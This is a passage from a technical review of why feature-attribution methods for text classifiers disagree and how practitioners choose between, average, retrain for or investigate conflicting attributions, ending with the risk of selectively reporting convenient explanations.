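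Both methods calculate the zeros correctly. Completeness requires the two scores to add up to zero, and the words play identical roles, so any complete method that treats identical roles alike must give (0, 0) with this baseline. Herbinger and colleagues give a similar example with the term $3X_1X_2$, where $X_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The effect of $X_1$ on its own is zero when averaged over $X_2$, although changing $X_1$ always changes the term.

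The underlying problem is that an attribution has too few numbers to describe fully how a model's output depends on the words. A 20-token text has 1,048,576 versions, depending on which tokens are present, and each has its own output. An attribution summarises them in 20 numbers, so many different models must share the same attribution. Scores for pairs of words help, and Bastings and Filippova point to an extension of Integrated Gradients that provides them. A pair score would reveal the $-2ab$ in the complaint classifier. But a 20-token text has only 190 pairs, still far too few to describe every possible rule.

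### What a single method can establish

One method is enough to show that a model relies on a word in some way. It is not enough to show that the model ignores one. The table assumes exact scores, without sampling error:

| Method | What a non-zero score shows | How a word that matters can score zero |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Removing the word from this text changes the output | Another word makes up for the loss |
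| Shapley values | The word changes the output in at least one version of the text | Its positive and negative effects cancel out |
| Plain gradient | Shifting the word's embedding slightly changes the output | The output is flat at this point but changes further away |
| Integrated Gradients | The output responds to the embedding somewhere between the baseline and the text | Positive and negative slopes cancel out along the path |

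Raw attention weights can't even establish that much, because a word can get a positive weight without affecting the output.

The evidence in the middle column also depends on how a method alters the text. A non-zero Shapley value might come entirely from versions of the text with most words masked, and the model will never receive such versions in use. Leave-one-out stays closest to the real text, so its non-zero scores are the easiest to interpret.

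None of these scores describes the steps by which the model reached its answer. Bastings and Filippova write that a list of weights per token is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense", and that we can hardly hope to understand a deep model's prediction fully from the input tokens alone. Suppose that masking "eastwood" in a film review sharply lowers a classifier's score for "favourable". The drop, which is the word's leave-one-out score, shows that the prediction depended on the name in that sentence. It doesn't show whether the classifier has learned that Eastwood's films get good reviews, responds to any actor's surname, or uses the name only in combination with the words around it.

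## What practitioners do when attributions conflict

Data scientists who explain models at work usually run several attribution methods, and most have seen the results conflict. Many then choose the method with the better reputation or the explanation that looks right to them. This evidence comes from two small studies by Krishna and colleagues, one using interviews and the other a later survey. Researchers have proposed more systematic responses, such as averaging the attributions or retraining the model.

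### Interviews with 25 data scientists

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 people for half an hour each at three American companies in technology and finance, all of whom used methods like LIME, SHAP and gradients in their daily work. Of the 25, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the methods had often disagreed. The researchers recruited them through their companies' explainable machine learning groups, whose members probably use more methods than the average developer.

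One interviewee recalled two explanations of a rejected loan application. Bankruptcy counted towards the rejection in one and against it in the other. The interviewee would have trusted the model's prediction given the first explanation but not the second.

All but one of the 25 practitioners said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME's are the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP's are Shapley values. Most still regarded a difference in the top features as a disagreement, and one said the methods should at least agree on the most important features and their order. But methods that compute different quantities can rank the same words in opposite orders, as leave-one-out and Shapley values did for the review with the redundant words "wonderful" and "superb".

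### How people chose between two explanations

The survey also had 25 participants, 13 from academia and 12 from industry. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews, although the paper's introduction calls the survey participants "another set" of data scientists.

Each participant saw five pairs of explanations. Each pair explained one prediction by a neural network that rated a defendant's risk of reoffending from tabular data rather than text, using seven features that included age, race and the number of earlier crimes. In 68% of the responses, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This figure doesn't measure how often explanations disagree in general, because the researchers selected the cases. Their selection method is also unclear, because the main text says that they looked for high disagreement, while the appendix says that they took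 the case with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods.

Participants who saw any disagreement could choose one of the explanations or answer "it depends", which they did 38% of the time. KernelSHAP was the favourite, chosen in 66.7% of disagreements, while gradient times input was chosen in only 7.0%. The participants gave three main reasons for their choices:

| Reason | All | Academia | Industry |
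|---|---|---|---|
| The method has a better theory or a newer paper | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| The explanation matches intuition | 32% | 40% | 26% |
| LIME and SHAP are the right methods for tables | 23% | 7.5% | 26% |

(The last row looks wrong. The two groups were almost the same size, so the overall figure should be about 17%.)

None of these reasons involves checking an explanation against the model, but the participants couldn't do this because they saw only two bar charts and short descriptions of the methods. The survey shows what people rely on when they can't run a test, but some participants might run one at work.

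Choosing by intuition is especially risky when the aim is to find faults in a model. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this "could be a sign of a biased underlying data distribution". Someone looking for the most sensible explanation would have discarded that one and missed the possible sign of bias.

Perhaps the best answer came from a participant who chose "it depends" and first wanted to know whether the purpose was to compare the defendant with a baseline individual or to understand the model's behaviour close to this case.

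### Where the 86% comes from

The survey ended by asking participants about their own work. Of the 20 who had used explanation methods before, 19 answered the questions about disagreement, and 14 of those said they encountered it in their work. Seven of the 14 resolved it with personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best documented software. Five had no clear way of resolving it, and the other two said they would measure how faithful the explanations were.

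Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of the survey's participants used ad hoc rules or were unsure what to do, but that figure is 12 of the 14 who had encountered conflicting attributions. Those 12 are only 48% of all 25 participants. Even if the 14 were a random sample of data scientists, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 96%. Only 6 of the 19 worked with text. The survey is good evidence that some professionals have no principled way of choosing, but it doesn't show how common this is among people who work with language models.

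### Asking people to judge

Neely and colleagues advise practitioners to try several methods and ask people to judge the results. People can say whether an attribution helps them with a task, but because they can't see which words the model used, they may prefer a plausible attribution to a faithful one.

Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, provide figures that show how large this risk is. Their toolkit runs eight attribution methods on a text classifier and scores each method for faithfulness, plausibility and simplicity. They demonstrated it on film reviews in which people had marked the phrases that justified the verdict. The classifier was XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. The table shows three of the nine measures:

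| Method | Soft comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Dropping curve (lower is better) | Match with human marking (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | .251 | .956 | .295 |
| SHAP with interactions | .185 | .937 | .296 |
| Gradient times input | .119 | .939 | .293 |
| Partition SHAP | .118 | .947 | .316 |
| Integrated Gradients | .116 | .891 | .294 |
| Guided backpropagation | .096 | .905 | .297 |
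| DeepLIFT | .095 | .882 | .295 |
| LIME | .089 | .920 | .294 |

Soft comprehensiveness and the dropping curve both measure faithfulness. Soft comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction changes when random parts of the important tokens' embeddings are blanked out. The dropping curve tracks how fast the model's performance falls as the highest-scored tokens are removed.

Partition SHAP matched the human annotations best on all three of the toolkit's plausibility measures, but on the four faithfulness measures it ranked fourth, seventh, seventh and last of the eight methods. People who judged the attributions by eye would probably have chosen Partition SHAP, which was a poor choice by the faithfulness measures.

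Measuring faithfulness instead of asking people doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because the measures also conflict. Of the eight methods, plain gradient ranks first by soft comprehensiveness and last by the dropping curve. The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of −0.74, so a method that does well on one tends to do badly on the other. In Dhaini and colleagues' table, plain gradient is best on both "soft" measures and DeepLIFT leads only on the dropping curve, which contradicts their conclusion that DeepLIFT is the most faithful method, particularly on the soft measures.

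One recommendation is to choose a method by the property that matters most for the task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) argues that no single form of explanation or measure is enough for every task. But a developer who prioritizes faithfulness still has to choose between measures that rank the methods in nearly opposite orders. Planting a cue in the developer's own model and data gives a clearer test, at least for cues of that kind.

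Other toolkits offer less help with the choice, according to Dhaini and colleagues. Captum includes 22 attribution methods but only two evaluation measures. Inseq, which is designed for models that generate text, has no built-in measures. Ferret, the closest alternative for text classifiers, has five methods and six measures. Twenty people tried EvalxNLP and gave it average ratings above 3 out of 5 on every question. The questions covered usability and satisfaction, not whether users chose a better method.

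### Averaging the attributions

Practitioners can also combine the conflicting attributions into one. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, cite three earlier works that do this, including Rieger and Hansen's *Aggregating explainability methods for neural networks stabilizes explanations* (2019). They report that combining the scores improves measures such as stability and pairwise rank agreement.

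If all the methods are estimating the same correct attribution $q$, there is a good argument for averaging. For attributions $a_1, \ldots, a_m$ with the average $\bar a$,

$$\lVert \bar a - q \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k} \lVert a_k - q \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k} \lVert a_k - \bar a \rVert^2 .$$

The last term is never negative, so the squared error of the average can't exceed the mean of the methods' squared errors. The more the methods differ, the more averaging helps. If their errors are independent, with mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$, the average's error has variance $\sigma^2/m$.

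If every two errors correlate at $\rho$, however, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big)}{m},$$

which stays above $\rho\sigma^2$ no matter how many methods are added. With four methods and a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes 37.5% of the variance, compared with 75% if the errors were independent. In the planted-cue tests on BERT, an average that included both gradient times input and zero-baseline Integrated Gradients would probably have counted the same mistakes twice and outvoted the more accurate plain gradient.

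Repeated KernelSHAP runs with different random seeds come close to meeting the conditions for averaging, because they estimate the same Shapley values and their sampling errors are independent. Averaging still can't correct an unsuitable baseline, which affects every run in the same way.

Different methods often have no common $q$. In the review with the words "wonderful", "superb" and "pleasant", the leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 0.3, and the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. Their averages are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3, which puts "pleasant" first, as leave-one-out does. But the averages no longer measure the effect of removing a word, and they don't add up to the model's output as Shapley values do. Averaging the ranks instead gives all three words a rank of 2, which loses the distinctions that each method made between them.

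Higher agreement is also poor evidence that an average is more accurate, because averaging raises agreement automatically. If two attributions have equal variance and a Pearson correlation of $r$, each correlates with their average at

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}} .$$

Two completely unrelated attributions would therefore both correlate with their average at 0.71.

### Training the model so that the methods agree

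Schwarzschild and colleagues change the model instead of the attributions. During training, they compute the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients attributions for each input and reward the model when the two are similar. The loss to be minimised is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[\mu\, s(E_1, E_2) + (1-\mu)\, p(E_1, E_2)\big],$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss, $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two attributions, $s$ is their Spearman correlation and $p$ their Pearson correlation. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much agreement counts relative to accuracy, and $\mu$ divides the reward between the two correlations. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second $\lambda$. That would reward disagreement, so it is probably a misprint.) Ranks change in jumps and have no useful derivative, so the researchers used a smooth approximation of them.

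They tested this with small neural networks, each with three hidden layers, on three tabular datasets about bank marketing, California housing and electricity, with six or seven features each. With $\lambda = 0.5$, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods on new housing data rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods that the loss did not include. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it rose from 56% to 79%, or from 0.12 to 0.58 in Kendall's tau.

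On the electricity data, increasing agreement lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Accuracy fell as $\lambda$ increased, but the networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets. A linear model is easier to explain, so there would have been little reason to use the networks if they had been no more accurate.

#### Whether the explanations become more faithful

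Training with such a loss might make the methods agree by making all their outputs equally uninformative. To check for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features, which a good model should ignore, and counted how often at least one of them ranked among the five most important features. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened in 11.8% of cases after normal training and 9.1% after consensus training. For SmoothGrad on the bank data, the share fell from 43.1% to less than 1%. Five features chosen at random would have included at least one of the added features in over 98% of cases.

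The test rules out the worst outcome, but it doesn't show that the attributions became more faithful. The consensus-trained network may have used the random features less, in which case a method no more faithful than before would also rank them lower. The test also doesn't measure whether the methods ranked the real features correctly.

The best reason to expect a real improvement is that the networks became closer to linear as $\lambda$ increased, and a list of scores describes a linear model much better than a model full of interactions. But linearity can't fully explain the higher agreement, because agreement hardly improved when the researchers made networks more linear with a standard technique that penalises large weights.

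That result is less surprising than it may seem, because sensitivity and saliency can differ even in a linear model. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients may therefore rank such a model's features differently. Schwarzschild and colleagues expected agreement between the two methods to make the network linear because they describe Integrated Gradients as the average gradient along the path. That description omits the final multiplication by the input, which causes the difference.

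Agreement between methods is weak evidence of faithfulness, and weaker still when a model is trained to increase it. Consensus training also produces a different model, as do the penalties that Jukić and colleagues applied to text classifiers, so neither can resolve a conflict about an existing model. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test their consensus loss on text, and they leave open whether people would make better judgements about models trained with it.

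### Checking whether the methods really disagree

Sarpong and Commey propose working out where a conflict comes from before trying to resolve it. Their protocol has four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same units, such as whole words.
2. Compare their baselines and how they fill in for absent words.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses more samples or steps.
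4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods still differ once everything in the first three steps matches.

#### A worked example

The sentence "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie" comes from Dhaini and colleagues' demonstration, in which XLM-RoBERTa misclassified it. Suppose a classifier wrongly calls it favourable, and that only "masterpiece" and "not" affect the result. The numbers below are invented. They are the classifier's logits for "favourable" when a mask token or a padding token replaces the missing words:

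| Words present | Mask token | Padding token |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −2 |
| "Masterpiece" only | 4 | 4 |
| "Not" only | 0 | −2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a developer has two attributions for the same prediction. Leave-one-out, applied to the logit with mask tokens, gives "masterpiece" a score of 1 and "not" a score of −3. KernelSHAP, applied to the probability with padding tokens, treats "master" and "piece" as separate tokens. If neither piece has any effect without the other, each gets 0.35 and "not" gets −0.08. "Not" has the largest score in magnitude under leave-one-out and the smallest under KernelSHAP.

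| Stage | Leave-one-out, "masterpiece" | Leave-one-out, "not" | KernelSHAP, "masterpiece" | KernelSHAP, "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 1 | −3 | 0.35 + 0.35 | −0.08 |
| Same output and units | 1 | −3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Same baseline | 1 | −3 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

(The KernelSHAP scores assume no sampling error.)

With KernelSHAP's original settings, "not" scored less than an eighth as much as the two pieces of "masterpiece" combined. Switching to the logit and whole words raises that ratio to a third, and replacing the padding with mask tokens raises it to three fifths, so the settings caused more than half of the apparent gap. For the third step, the developer can eliminate sampling error by running the classifier on all 512 masked versions of the nine-word sentence.

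The methods still disagree about which word has the larger effect, so the difference is substantive. It comes from an interaction between the words, because "not" has no effect by itself but lowers the logit by 3 when "masterpiece" is present. Leave-one-out includes the full −3 in both words' scores, while Shapley values split it equally between them.

The developer can now see that the classifier did respond to "not", but the word would have had to lower the logit by more than 4 to change the prediction. Because only two words are relevant, the four logits in the mask column explain the mistake better than either attribution does.

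#### Where the protocol falls short

Developers can't complete the second step for some pairs of methods. Plain gradients and raw attention weights have no explicit baseline or filler for absent words that could be matched to KernelSHAP's. The developer then has to decide which method measures what they want to know.

Matching the listed settings also isn't always enough. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP can share an output, a baseline and whole-word units, but Integrated Gradients runs the model on blends of the baseline and the text, which KernelSHAP never does. The protocol doesn't require a shared path or perturbation distribution, although Sarpong and Commey's own principle for interpreting disagreements does. This omission helped in the "masterpiece" example, because the remaining difference between leave-one-out and Shapley values revealed the interaction.

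Sarpong and Commey propose the protocol but report no trial of it. Its third step can also require a lot of computation, since KernelSHAP's rankings were not fully stable even with 8,000 variants per text in experiments by Yang and colleagues.

### Using disagreement as a reason to look closer

Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, use contradictions between methods to decide where to investigate. Their software explains a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It displays attributions from LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP (which computes Shapley values efficiently for trees) next to if-then rules extracted from the forest. Users look for ranges of a feature where the explanations conflict, compare the explanations with what they know about the subject, and may then change the data, the rules or the choice of method.

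Kathirgamanathan and colleagues applied this display to credit applications and weather data, and in both cases it revealed conflicts between rules and attributions that a single method would have hidden. Three specialists who tried it found it useful for identifying influential features and avoiding too much trust in predictions. The one without a background in explainable AI found it harder to relate the rules to the attributions. Three people are too few to establish whether closer inspection leads to better decisions.

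Some of the conflicts on the display may also be only apparent. The software counts how many rules contain a feature range, but a range can occur in many rules that apply to few cases. The count and the attribution measure different things, so a high count with an attribution near zero is not a contradiction. The first steps of Sarpong and Commey's protocol would be useful before anyone spends time on an inspection.

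Using disagreement as a warning sign raises two further problems with transformers. The methods disagree on almost every text, so flagging every disagreement would flag nearly all of them. A developer could flag only texts with unusually low agreement for that model and text length, but Jukić and colleagues found lower agreement on texts that a model learns easily than on ambiguous ones. Reviewers might therefore end up checking the predictions that least need it.

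Disagreement between methods is thus a poor guide to which predictions are wrong. It is more useful for investigating a text that already matters for another reason, such as one the model is known to have gotten wrong. In the "masterpiece" example, the developer knew the prediction was wrong, and the disagreement helped show why.

### Choosing the most convenient attribution

All these responses assume that the person choosing between attributions wants to understand the model. A company that has to justify a decision may prefer the attribution that makes the decision look fair. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) and *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals et al., 2023) both warn of this.

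The number of available settings makes such a choice easy. Suppose a company's classifier rejects a job application partly because of a word that reveals the applicant's sex, and each version of Integrated Gradients has a 30% chance of leaving this word out of the top five. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues tested eight versions of the method. If the eight results were independent, the chance that at least one left out the word would be $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%. Real versions have much in common, so the true figure would be lower, but the company could also try LIME, KernelSHAP and several baselines.

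This kind of selection is harder to detect than tampering with a model to fool LIME or SHAP. The model is unchanged and every published score is correct, so an auditor who repeats the calculation will get the same result. A data scientist can also hide an unwelcome word unintentionally by picking whichever explanation best matches intuition, as many did in Krishna and colleagues' survey.

Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Researchers would report the output explained, the units, the baseline, the treatment of absent features, the path or sampling design, the number of samples and the random seeds. They would also report the method's mathematical guarantees, a check that the attribution depends on the model's weights, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses. Readers could then see what an attribution measures and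 more easily notice an unusual baseline.

However, the checklist has no item for attributions that the researchers computed and then left out. A company could complete all ten items truthfully while reporting only the most favourable of twenty attempts. To prevent this, the company would have to commit to the method and settings before seeing any results, or let the auditor choose them and run the model.
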